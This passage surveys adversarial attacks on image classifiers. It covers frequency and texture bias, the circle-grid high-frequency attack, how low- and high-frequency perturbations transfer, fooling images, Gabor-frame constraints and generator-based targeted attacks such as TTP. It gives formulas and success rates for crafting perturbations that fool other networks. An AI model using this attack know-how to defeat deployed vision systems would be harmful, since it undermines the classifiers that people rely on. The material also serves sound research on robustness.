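$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

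Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The method works because a suitably scaled Fourier transform of the gradient is also the gradient with respect to the strength of each wave. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a picture. Wider rings also contain more waves, so a high $P_k$ far from the centre doesn't mean the network is especially sensitive to any one of them.

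Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 validation photographs per dataset. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and the pattern varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. These results don't support a general claim that classifiers rely on high frequencies. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affects robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) recommend training on images with a diverse range of frequencies to avoid bias toward particular frequencies.

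### Why texture is not the same as high frequency

Researchers often link these findings to texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A person still sees a cat, but an ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. For a picture of elephant skin alone, it gave "Indian elephant" 81.4%.

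The bias towards texture comes at least partly from the training images. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet altered by style transfer, it learned to recognise objects by shape. Wang, Shi and Wang cite this work for the claim that ImageNet networks are strongly biased towards both texture and shape, but Geirhos and Michaelis found a bias towards texture rather than shape.

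Zhang and colleagues go further and interpret texture bias as a bias towards high frequencies. But a texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, and it can repeat at any spacing. Photographing a brick wall from half the distance doubles the spacing of the bricks in the picture and halves their frequency, although the texture is the same. In a close-up of a giraffe, the patches might repeat every 50 pixels, which is a low frequency by any of the definitions in the first section.

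High frequencies also include sharp outlines, as the edge example in the first section showed, and a picture containing only high frequencies can look like a line drawing. A network that recognises a cat in such a picture may be using its shape. One could separate the two biases by giving the cat a coarse texture, then blurring the picture until the fine detail is gone but the texture remains. If the network still chose the label that matches the texture, high frequencies couldn't be the reason.

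### An attack with no surrogate

Zhang and colleagues' attack needs no surrogate, no queries to the victim and no training data. The attacker draws a pattern $x_p$, blurs the photograph $x$ with a Gaussian filter $W$, adds the pattern's high frequencies and clips the result to the budget:

$$x^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(W * x + \lambda\,(x_p - W * x_p)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and a 17-by-17 filter with $\sigma = 4$. The formula replaces the photograph's high frequencies with those of the pattern, but clipping undoes some of this, as they acknowledge. In the five-pixel row, for example, with a budget of 16, the bright pixel would end at 124 instead of 120.

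The pattern consists of 12 concentric circles, shrunk and repeated in a 6-by-6 grid. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because they expected continuous, repeated and closely spaced lines to form strong features unrelated to the photograph. In support of this, they found that random noise caused more errors when all the pixels in a row changed in the same direction. Adding more circles to the pattern also increased errors.

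The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten networks labelled correctly, so mistakes on unaltered images don't inflate the results. The table shows the average error rate at the usual perturbation budget of 16.

| Source of the added high frequencies | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a robin | 25.7% |
| Photograph of a Norfolk terrier | 33.1% |
| Photograph of a mushroom | 36.6% |
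| Photograph labelled "capitulum" (a flower head or ear of grain) | 39.0% |
| One large set of circles | 64.8% |
| Circles in a 6-by-6 grid | 88.7% |
| Circles in a 6-by-6 grid, without blurring the photograph first | 84.7% |

The last two rows show that blurring the photograph first adds only four percentage points. Most of the effect comes from the circles, so the attack works mainly by adding new high frequencies rather than removing the old ones. The choice of pattern matters a great deal, since even the most effective of the four photographs caused less than half as many errors as the grid of circles.

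The error rate also varied by network, and was 70.3% on SENet but above 97% on three small networks designed for limited hardware. At a budget of 25.5, the average error rate was 98.1%, compared with 68.7% for the best earlier attack of this kind. The strongest ordinary transfer attack in the comparison averaged 88.8% at a budget of 16 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but only 65.3% with Inception v3. A drawn pattern can therefore be as effective as an optimised perturbation when the attacker accepts any wrong label. The pattern also caused an average error rate of 38.9% on nine classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft at a budget of 10.

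The attack has no target label, but the wrong labels are far from random. On ResNet-152, 75.8% of the mislabelled pictures were classified as "shower curtain". Zhang and colleagues point out that photographs of shower curtains often contain similar repeating circles. If the attacker had chosen "shower curtain" as the target beforehand, the attack would have succeeded on about 66% of pictures on ResNet-152, 47% on MobileNet and 10% on SENet. These figures are each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors labelled "shower curtain".

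These figures are high for an attack without a surrogate, but Zhang and colleagues noticed which label the attack produced only after running it. An attacker who wants "airliner" would need a pattern that many networks associate with airliners. Zhang and colleagues leave the search for such patterns to future work.

### The bull mastiff test

Wang, Shi and Wang tried the most obvious source of such a pattern, a photograph of the target itself. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the high frequencies of each with those of one photograph of a bull mastiff, a breed of dog:

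$$W * x + (x_{\text{target}} - W * x_{\text{target}})$$

They call the untargeted success rate promising and the targeted one unsatisfactory. The table compares their results with the same networks' error rates on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Those error rates are calculated from the accuracies in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for a widely used collection of trained networks.

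| Network | Errors after the replacement | Errors on clean photographs | Difference in points | Labelled "bull mastiff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.4% | 22.6% | −1.2 | 6.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.1% | 25.6% | +14.5 | 0.3% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 35.4% | 25.8% | +9.6 | 1.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 41.5% | 28.1% | +13.4 | 0.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.5% | 22.7% | +9.8 | 0.9% |

Wang, Shi and Wang don't mention excluding photographs that the networks already mislabelled. If they excluded none, and used networks with these accuracies, mistakes that the networks also make on unaltered photographs could explain about two thirds or more of the errors on every network, and all of them on ResNet-101. The replacement would then have made the other four networks mislabel only about 13% to 20% of the photographs they would otherwise have labelled correctly. With 1,000 images, sampling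 error is up to about three percentage points, so the difference for ResNet-101 is consistent with the replacement having no effect.

There are hints that Wang, Shi and Wang did filter the images. ResNet-101 labelled 61 of them "bull mastiff", although a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs should contain only about one. It is odd that its total error rate didn't rise as well, unless the original images contained few mistakes. The results also resemble those of Zhang and colleagues, who used filtered images and found that the high frequencies of ordinary photographs caused error rates of 19% to 37% on DenseNet-121 and 33% to 51% on MobileNet. If Wang, Shi and Wang did filter the images, nearly all the errors came from the replacement.

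Even then, the errors may have little to do with bull mastiffs. The replacement removes a photograph's own fine detail and adds another's, and either change could cause mistakes. Wang, Shi and Wang report no control that only removes the high frequencies, and none that replaces them with high frequencies from another class. Zhang and colleagues' four photographs, of a robin, a terrier, a mushroom and a capitulum, are a rough substitute for the second control. They caused average error rates of 26% to 39%, so the bull mastiff's untargeted results are about what one would expect from any photograph.

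The targeted results are more specific to the bull mastiff, but they are weak on most networks. DenseNet-121 gave the target label to three images and MobileNet to four, which could include a real bull mastiff and a few ordinary mistakes. The 61 images on ResNet-101 are clearly more than chance, but they could be photographs of similar animals. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would include roughly 130 dogs and other canines, which are probably much easier to get labeled as a bull mastiff than a teapot is. Wang, Shi and Wang don't report the original labels of the 61 images.

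Wang, Shi and Wang nevertheless conclude that the test shows a targeted attack that embeds frequency information is feasible, and that it did better than several existing methods, such as MI-FGSM. In their main experiments, MI-FGSM images produced the target label on other networks 0.1% to 0.8% of the time. The bull mastiff test had success rates above that range on three networks, but not on DenseNet-121 or MobileNet. MI-FGSM was also limited to a budget of 16, whereas the replacement formula has no limit, and they don't mention one for this test.

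A better test would use only photographs that each network labels correctly, exclude those of dogs, and apply the same budget throughout. It would compare the effect of high frequencies from several bull mastiff photographs with the effects of high frequencies from other animals and of plain blurring. If only the bull mastiffs' high frequencies made the label "bull mastiff" much more common, the fine detail in their photographs would have to contain something the networks associate with the breed.

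## Which frequencies do adversarial perturbations occupy, and which of them transfer?

The frequencies that adversarial perturbations occupy depend on the photographs, the network's training and the attacker's method. Confining perturbations to low frequencies helps untargeted attacks transfer to some defended ImageNet classifiers, but doesn't help them transfer between undefended ones. There is only weak evidence that any particular frequency band helps targeted attacks transfer.

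Classifiers' sensitivity to high frequencies doesn't imply that attacks produce high-frequency perturbations or that such perturbations transfer, though people often merge these three claims. A network can be sensitive to fine stripes but even more sensitive to broad ones, and an attack on it would then mostly use the broad ones. A perturbation made of fine detail can also fool the surrogate it was computed on every time without changing anything that another network uses.

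### The spectrum of an ordinary perturbation

To find which frequencies perturbations occupy, Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, apparently from CIFAR-10, subtracted the original image from the altered one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then averaged the results over the images that fooled the network.

For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were on average about equally strong at all frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, they lay mostly at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural photographs.

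A flat spectrum can be mistaken for a high-frequency one because most of the waves are short. If every wave is equally strong, the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction holds only 1/64 (1.6%) of the perturbation's energy, which is the sum of its squared changes. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues can therefore say both that the perturbations spread evenly over the spectrum and that they have more high-frequency content than photographs.

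They also warn that these statistics depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. Their heat maps show that ordinary networks make errors at nearly all frequencies, so they expect an attacker who searches only among low frequencies to succeed easily. For the same reason, they don't expect JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, to stop a determined attacker.

### Why CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to ImageNet

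Maiya and colleagues compared datasets by running PGD on ResNet-18 networks, taking the gradient of the largest logit with respect to the perturbation, and computing the DCT of that gradient. On CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies in a network without adversarial training, and adversarial training shifted it towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. VGG-16 networks, resized images and a different limit on the perturbation gave similar results.

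They then restricted the attack itself to chosen frequencies:

$$\delta_f = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(D^{-1}(D(\nabla_x J) \odot M)\big)$$

$D$ is the DCT, $M$ is a table with 1 for each frequency to keep and 0 for each to remove, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. High-frequency perturbations worked best against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and low-frequency ones worked best against the adversarially trained network. On the two ImageNet datasets, adversarial training made the network more robust at all frequencies without reversing the trend.

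The datasets also differ in how much networks need low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect, except on CIFAR-10.

However, their plots show gradients rather than finished perturbations. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, as Maiya and colleagues note. The plots also use histogram equalisation, which can make small differences look large.

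Their "low" band is also broad, covering about half of their 64 frequencies. If these are the frequencies of an 8-by-8 block of pixels, as their diagram suggests, the low half includes stripes that repeat every 2.7 pixels. Such stripes are too fine to count as low-frequency in the main settings of the two low-frequency attacks described below.

### The network's own bias

The spectrum also depends on which frequencies the network has learned to use. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and networks trained only on low-frequency images. For 32-pixel images, their low-pass filter kept waves with a period of at least 4 pixels. They averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations with a budget of 8 over 2,000 test images.

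Perturbations for the network trained on low frequencies were mostly low-frequency. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, their spectrum showed the square outline of the training filter. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attack with access to the network finds the frequencies that the network is sensitive to.

They also filtered the finished perturbations to compare how much the high- and low-frequency parts lowered accuracy. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the high-frequency part lowered accuracy more than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the low-frequency part lowered it more. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels, but its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so image size alone can't explain the difference between datasets.

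The next table gives the accuracy of their three CIFAR-10 networks. The blurred pictures keep only waves that repeat every 8 pixels or more.

| Network | Complete pictures | Blurred pictures | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained on low frequencies | 92.0% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.0% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The network trained on low frequencies hardly uses fine detail, yet the attack succeeds against it almost every time, so ignoring high frequencies doesn't make a network robust.

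Adversarial training moves perturbations towards low frequencies on ImageNet as well. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), perturbations made on an adversarially trained ImageNet network had more low-frequency energy than those made on an ordinary one. This might help explain why slightly robust surrogates produce targeted images that transfer better. But this network was trained on perturbations with a radius of up to 4, while the best surrogates in Springer and colleagues' tests were trained with a limit of about 0.1. If both limits measure perturbation size in the same way, the result is only weak evidence about slightly robust surrogates.

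### How few frequencies an attack needs

Guo and colleagues tested how narrow a frequency band an attacker can use. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation, but let it adjust only the lowest-frequency cosine waves. The attack was untargeted and had full access to the network. The last column gives the root mean square change, calculated from their mean squared errors.

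| Waves kept in each direction | Values the attack can adjust | Success | Change in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

The attack still always succeeded when it could adjust only the lowest-frequency eighth of the waves in each direction, although it needed a somewhat larger change to the image. With only 49 adjustable waves per colour channel, it succeeded more than half the time.

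Guo and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that sends a victim classifier many noisy versions of a picture and estimates a gradient from the outputs. Using only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction raised the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 98.6% and cut the average number of queries from 31,879 to 17,558. Low-frequency perturbations can therefore produce a chosen label. But this attack uses the victim's outputs at every step, so its results aren't evidence about transfer.

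An attack can avoid low frequencies instead. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, make the network's internal response to a picture less like its response to the original and more like its response to a very different picture. They tested the untargeted version, which adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1$$

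Here $x'$ is the altered picture, and $\phi$ keeps only the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine detail. With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues use, $\phi$ replaces each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. Raising two pixels in a block and lowering the other two by the same amount does not change $\phi(x')$, so it incurs no penalty.

The penalty only discourages low-frequency changes. On a CIFAR-10 surrogate network, to which the attacker had full access, it reduced the low-frequency change from 0.07 to 0.03, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.96% to 99.94%.

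Luo and colleagues also measured other attacks, which provides a rough check on the spectra above. If a perturbation's spectrum were flat, the block averages would hold a quarter of its energy. For PGD, the reported averages imply about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues that CIFAR-10 perturbations lean towards high frequencies, and with Huang and colleagues that CIFAR-100 perturbations do so less. (The shares are approximate, and some of the perturbation lengths in the same table are larger than the stated budget allows.)

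### Why smoothing may help an attack transfer

These results show that perturbations in many frequency bands can fool a network, but not which bands will also fool a second network. A common way to improve transfer is to smooth the surrogate's gradient before each step, as the translation-invariant method does. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* reports that one earlier group improved transfer by suppressing the perturbation's high frequencies, and that a team that applied a Gaussian filter to the gradient won a 2018 attack contest.

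Smoothing a gradient $g$ with a grid of weights $W$ multiplies each wave in it by a fixed factor:

$$\widehat{W * g}(u,v) = \widehat{W}(u,v)\;\widehat{g}(u,v)$$

The hats stand for Fourier transforms. For a Gaussian filter, the factor is near 1 for long waves and near 0 for short ones. Averaging over shifted copies has a similar effect. A shift of two pixels swaps the light and dark parts of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, so averaging the original with the shifted copy cancels the stripes. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels hardly change.

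Removing high frequencies helps if networks' gradients differ most in their fine detail. For example, suppose two networks' gradients each have an energy of 50, of which 2 units come from patterns they share and 48 are unrelated. The cosine between them is $2/50 = 0.04$, about the highest average that Liu and colleagues measured. If the low frequencies contain 1 of the shared units but only 4 of the unrelated ones, removing the high frequencies raises the cosine to $1/(1 + 4) = 0.2$.

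But the benefit of filtering depends on which frequencies contain the differences. If the low frequencies contained 24 of the unrelated units, the cosine would still be $1/25 = 0.04$ after filtering, and the attacker would have discarded half of the shared signal without any benefit.

In *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, Wujunde (2019) suggests why fine detail may be specific to each network. To compute a gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker works backwards through every layer. Wujunde thinks this leaves a grid-like pattern that grows from layer to layer and depends on the network's structure. The explanation is plausible, but Wujunde doesn't compare different networks' gradients band by band, which would test it directly.

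Smoothing the gradient also leaves some fine detail in the perturbation, because most of these attacks then take the gradient's sign. This turns a smooth wave into a square wave, which jumps between two values. For wide stripes, almost a fifth of the square wave's energy lies at frequencies above that of the original wave. Filtering the finished perturbation would remove these frequencies but could exceed the perturbation budget, because a square wave with an amplitude of 16 levels becomes a smooth wave with peaks of about 20.

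### Testing the bands against each other

Limiting an attack to low frequencies also leaves it fewer values to adjust, which might make the search easier. To separate this effect from that of frequency, Sharma and colleagues compared four types of mask that keep the same number of cosine waves: the lowest, the middle, the highest or a random selection. They tested each type at four sizes, keeping about 73%, 18%, 5% or 1% of all waves in a picture 299 pixels wide.

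They used MI-FGSM on 1,000 images from the development set of the 2017 contest. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16 and ran for one or ten steps, and targeted attacks had a budget of 32 and ran for ten. The surrogates were Inception v3 or a set of three networks, in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The victims were NASNet, an ordinary network; an adversarially trained network; and the same adversarially trained network behind each of four defences from the contest.

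The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three masks throughout, so a smaller search space doesn't explain its success. Compared with unrestricted MI-FGSM, it made untargeted attacks transfer much better to defended models but didn't improve transfer between ordinary networks. Gaussian smoothing of the perturbation produced the same trends.

Removing fine detail from perturbations helped attacks on defended networks but not on undefended ones, which counts against the idea that fine detail is mostly specific to one network. Sharma and colleagues suggest instead that adversarial training protects ImageNet networks mainly against perturbations outside the low frequencies. In their tests, the defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one.

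Yin and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise from a very narrow band around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. But Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness at low frequencies on ImageNet too. They used a different training method and smaller networks, so the weakness may be specific to certain defences.

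The advantage of low frequencies also depends on the dataset. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using another such network as the surrogate. The untargeted error rate fell from 38.1% with all frequencies to 20.0% with only the four lowest in each direction. With an ordinary surrogate, the error rate never exceeded 14.4%, compared with 12.9% on unaltered pictures, so those perturbations hardly transferred.

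The targeted attacks failed to transfer to defended victims with or without the low-frequency mask. This is weak evidence against low frequencies, because the attacks ran for only ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues later found that targeted attacks may need hundreds. In addition, two of the four sources were single Inception v3 networks, which are poor surrogates for targeted attacks.

The budget may also favour low frequencies. It sets the same limit per pixel for a broad patch as for fine noise, so two attacks with the same budget may not be equally visible. At a budget of 16, Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations were visible when the mask kept 18% of the waves or fewer, although they didn't change what people recognised in the picture. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) criticises such perturbations as easy to see even when they are small. Maiya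 and colleagues, who mostly used a budget of 4 on ImageNet, call them imperceptible on larger datasets.

Attacks that avoid low frequencies may also transfer. Luo and colleagues report that their high-frequency perturbations transfer better across networks and datasets than those of earlier attacks. But their attack changes the network's internal features instead of using a classification loss, so the choice of frequency band may not explain the improvement.

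### Random changes to the spectrum

Some attacks change the frequencies of the picture during optimisation without confining the perturbation to a band. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, describe the gradient that such attacks use in a general form:

$$g = \nabla_\delta\, J\big(D^{-1}\,\mathrm{mask}(D(x+\delta)),\; y\big)$$

The attacker transforms the altered picture into frequencies, applies a mask, transforms it back and computes the gradient. The mask can keep one band, or it can multiply each frequency by a random factor. With random factors $m$ and a transform such as the DCT, the chain rule gives

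$$g = D^{-1}\big(m \odot D(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y))\big)$$

where $x'$ is the masked picture. The random factors therefore change both the picture that the surrogate classifies and the strength of each wave in the gradient. Stripes of a certain width might have half their usual contrast at one step and one and a half times their usual contrast at the next.

If the attacker draws new factors at each step, this works much like random resizing, because a perturbation that succeeds only with one exact balance of frequencies gains little over many steps. The mask covers the whole picture, not just the perturbation as in the work of Sharma and colleagues. The finished perturbation can therefore contain any frequency, so the attack's success isn't evidence that either high or low frequencies transfer better.

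### Low-frequency fooling images

The most striking targeted results for low frequencies come from Wujunde's fooling images. An attacker optimises a fooling image to produce a chosen label, without starting from a photograph or limiting the changes, and the image is supposed to look meaningless to people. Wujunde made these images on VGG-19 with "starfish" as the target and tested 100 per method on other networks.

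Some methods applied random rotations, scaling and shifts to the image while optimising it, or adjusted its Fourier waves instead of its pixels. Two others drew the image with a CPPN, a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour and tends to produce smooth patterns. One adjusted the CPPN using VGG-19's gradients, and the other used an evolutionary search.

| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet |
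|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Random rotation, scaling and shifts | 67% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Fourier waves | 72% | 76% | 83% | 75% |
| Both | 78% | 81% | 78% | 83% |
| CPPN with gradients | 96% | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| CPPN with evolutionary search | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Wujunde concludes that low-frequency images transfer better because they are less closely tied to one network's structure. The last row doesn't fit this explanation. Both CPPN methods produce smooth images but only one transfers, so low frequencies are not sufficient for transfer.

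The other rows have confounds as well. Random rotations and shifts can improve transfer by making the image's effect depend less on exact positions, whatever its frequencies. Adjusting Fourier waves instead of pixels doesn't in itself remove high frequencies. With a suitably scaled transform, ordinary gradient descent takes the same steps in both cases, so the benefit must come from some other detail, such as giving long waves more weight.

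The images may also contain visible features of a starfish. Wujunde uses techniques similar to those researchers use to visualise what a network has learned, and suggests that the low-frequency images are closer to natural ones. If an image shows something like a starfish's arms, other networks may recognise them. One could check this by asking people to pick the starfish image from a set made for many different targets.

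Wujunde then trained a network to alter photographs so that VGG-19 responds to them as it does to the fooling images. On the same four victims, the altered photographs produced the target label 87% to 92% of the time, with a root mean square change of 5.7. Another table in the same paper implies success rates of only 63% to 70% at a change of 5.2. The method did not limit the change to each pixel, and the tests focused on a single target, so these rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that limit each pixel's change to 16 and are tested on many targets.

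### Does an attacker need to choose a band?

Kouni and colleagues argue that researchers have chosen high or low frequencies without a good theoretical reason. They also object that many attacks select frequencies while computing the gradient but still limit the perturbation pixel by pixel, so the limit doesn't account for the structure that the attack is designed to use.

They replace the cosine waves with a Gabor frame, a set of short wave patterns that each cover only part of a picture. An ordinary Fourier wave extends across the whole picture, so it can't describe fine detail in one corner by itself. A Gabor pattern can. In one dimension, the patterns are

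$$\psi_{k,p}(j) = e^{2\pi i \beta p j/n}\; w(j - \alpha k)$$

where $w$ is a window that fades the wave out, $\alpha$ is the distance between neighbouring windows and $\beta$ is the spacing between frequencies. A row of $n$ pixels has $n^2/(\alpha\beta)$ patterns. With $n = 224$ and $\alpha = \beta = 8$, for example, there are 784, or 3.5 for each pixel, so the patterns overlap and the same perturbation can be built from them in many ways.

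Instead of limiting each pixel, Kouni and colleagues limit a weighted sum over the patterns:

$$\delta^{T} M \delta \le \epsilon^2, \qquad M = \Psi^{*} D\, \Psi$$

Here $\Psi$ measures how much of each pattern the perturbation contains, $\Psi^{*}$ is its conjugate transpose, and $D$ is now a matrix of weights. Patterns that overlap strongly with others get lower weights, so redundant patterns don't dominate the sum. If $M$ were the identity matrix, the formula would limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. With other values, it allows longer changes in some directions than in others. The attack then follows the gradient within this limit, without a mask that excludes high or low frequencies.

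Kouni and colleagues report that their attack preserves the image's structure and transfers better than representative pixel-based and frequency-based attacks, including to defended networks. They take this as evidence that the shape of the limit matters more than a fixed choice between high and low frequencies.

The limit in their method still favours certain changes before the attack begins, because the weights in $D$ depend only on the Gabor patterns, not on any network or photograph. The attacker also has to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Kouni and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. In their example pictures, the competing attacks have a per-pixel budget of 8 on ImageNet and 16 on CIFAR-100, while the new attack has its own limit with a separate scaling factor. The fairness of the comparison depends on that factor, because a looser limit could improve transfer by itself.

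The attack raises the loss on the true label, so its results are for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack would instead need to lower the loss on a chosen label, and the frequencies that work best for that may be different.

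## How does a trained generator produce targeted perturbations?

A generator is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a copy altered to make other classifiers give a target label chosen in advance. Training a generator takes a lot of computation, but once trained it can alter a new photograph in a few thousandths of a second. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best of three generators made ordinary victim classifiers give the target label more often than most iterative attacks, which optimise each image separately, but less often than the best of them. Claims of a much larger lead for generators mostly come from comparisons with weak iterative attacks.

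### The training loop

Let $G_\theta$ be a generator with weights $\theta$, $f$ the surrogate and $y^*$ the target label. Most designs repeat these steps:

1. Pass a batch of photographs $x$ through the generator.
2. Clip the output so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget $\epsilon$.
3. Pass the clipped pictures through the surrogate and compute a loss that is low when the surrogate's response fits the target.
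4. Adjust the generator's weights to lower the loss, and leave the surrogate's weights frozen.

With cross-entropy as the loss $J$ and a learning rate $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, J\big(f(\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(G_\theta(x))),\, y^*\big)$$

Training backpropagates the gradient through the surrogate to the pixel values, as in an iterative attack, and then through the generator to its weights. Updating these weights affects every later image, whereas an iterative attack uses the gradient to change only one. To attack a new image after training, the attacker needs only the first two steps, which require neither the surrogate nor any gradients.

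Many generators output a complete picture instead of a perturbation. Clipping this picture to the budget makes the training gradient zero at any pixel whose output is outside the allowed range. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 16, outputs of 170 and 180 both become 116, so moving from one to the other doesn't change the clipped picture.

To avoid this, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) computes the perturbation as $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(u)$, where $u$ is the generator's raw output. At a budget of $\epsilon = 16$, $u = 0.5$ changes a pixel value by 7.4 levels and $u = 2$ changes it by 15.4. The change never exceeds the budget, and the gradient becomes small near the limit without reaching zero.

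### Why training on many pictures may help

An iterative attack can use any detail of a photograph that raises the surrogate's score for the target class. A generator has one set of weights for tens of thousands of photographs, so learning a perturbation that works on only one of them hardly lowers the average loss. Learning a pattern that works on beagles, teapots and landscapes lowers it much more. Patterns that the surrogate associates with the target class are obvious candidates, and other networks may have learned some of them too.

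Yang and colleagues tested whether the perturbations contain such patterns. They stretched each perturbation from the range −16 to 16 to the full range of 0 to 255 and showed it to a classifier on its own, without the photograph. The classifier assigned it the target label with high confidence, and the stretched perturbations also worked on other networks. Perturbations from MI-FGSM, the iterative attack with momentum, behaved like noise in the same test.

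The choice of training pictures seems to matter little. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained generators on paintings and tested them on photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 gave the target label 84.8% of the time for generators trained on paintings and 81.6% for those trained on photographs.

But a generator can fit its surrogate too closely no matter how many pictures it trains on. The generators that Naseer and colleagues trained against VGG-19 succeeded 98.5% of the time on VGG-19 but only 45.8% of the time on DenseNet-121. Training against four VGG networks at once raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 to 71.4%.

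### Matching real pictures of the target

Poursaeed and colleagues published generative adversarial perturbations (GAP) in 2018, the first generator that adapted its perturbation to each image. For targeted attacks, the generator is trained to lower the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label. The cross-domain attack (CDA) of 2019 applies cross-entropy to the change in the logits, $z(x^*) - z(x)$, instead of to the new logits, $z(x^*)$. The generator therefore has to raise the target's logit above its value for the original image, because a logit that was already high does not reduce the loss.

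Naseer and colleagues argue that both losses tie the generator to the surrogate's boundaries between classes, which differ from network to network. Their design, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), tries instead to make the surrogate respond to altered pictures as it does to real pictures of the target. Let $P'$ be the surrogate's softmax output for an altered picture and $Q$ its output for a real target picture. The main loss is

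$$L = D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P'), \qquad D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P'_j \log\frac{P'_j}{Q_j}$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two outputs are the same. Suppose a surrogate with two labels gives a real goose photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "goose" and 0.1 for "duck". An altered beagle photograph that gets 0.999 for "goose" has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.001, but its TTP loss is about 0.47. The TTP loss reaches zero when the altered photograph also gets 0.9 for "goose". This loss discourages the extreme confidence at which cross-entropy's gradient fades, and it provides the generator with information about which other classes real geese resemble.

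TTP adds two more terms to the loss. One applies the same comparison to rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the training photographs. The other measures how similar the surrogate's responses are to one another across a batch of altered pictures and their altered copies. Training pushes these similarities towards those among the surrogate's responses to real target pictures.

With an ordinary surrogate, TTP still matches a set of 1,000 class scores, so the main results don't establish that it doesn't rely on class boundaries. Naseer and colleagues ran a better test with MoCo, a network trained without labels, as the surrogate. TTP still outperformed GAP and CDA, which used networks trained with labels.

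TTP also blurs the generator's output with a fixed filter $W$ before clipping it:

$$x^* = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\; \max(W * G_\theta(x),\; x-\epsilon))\big)$$

Naseer and colleagues use a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter to discourage redundant high frequencies. But the filter smooths the generator's output rather than the perturbation, so clipping the output afterwards can bring sharp changes back. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the value 100 and the blurred output is 170, 130, 70 and 30. Clipping to within 16 levels of the original gives 116, 116, 84 and 84, so the perturbation jumps by 32 levels between the second and third pixels.

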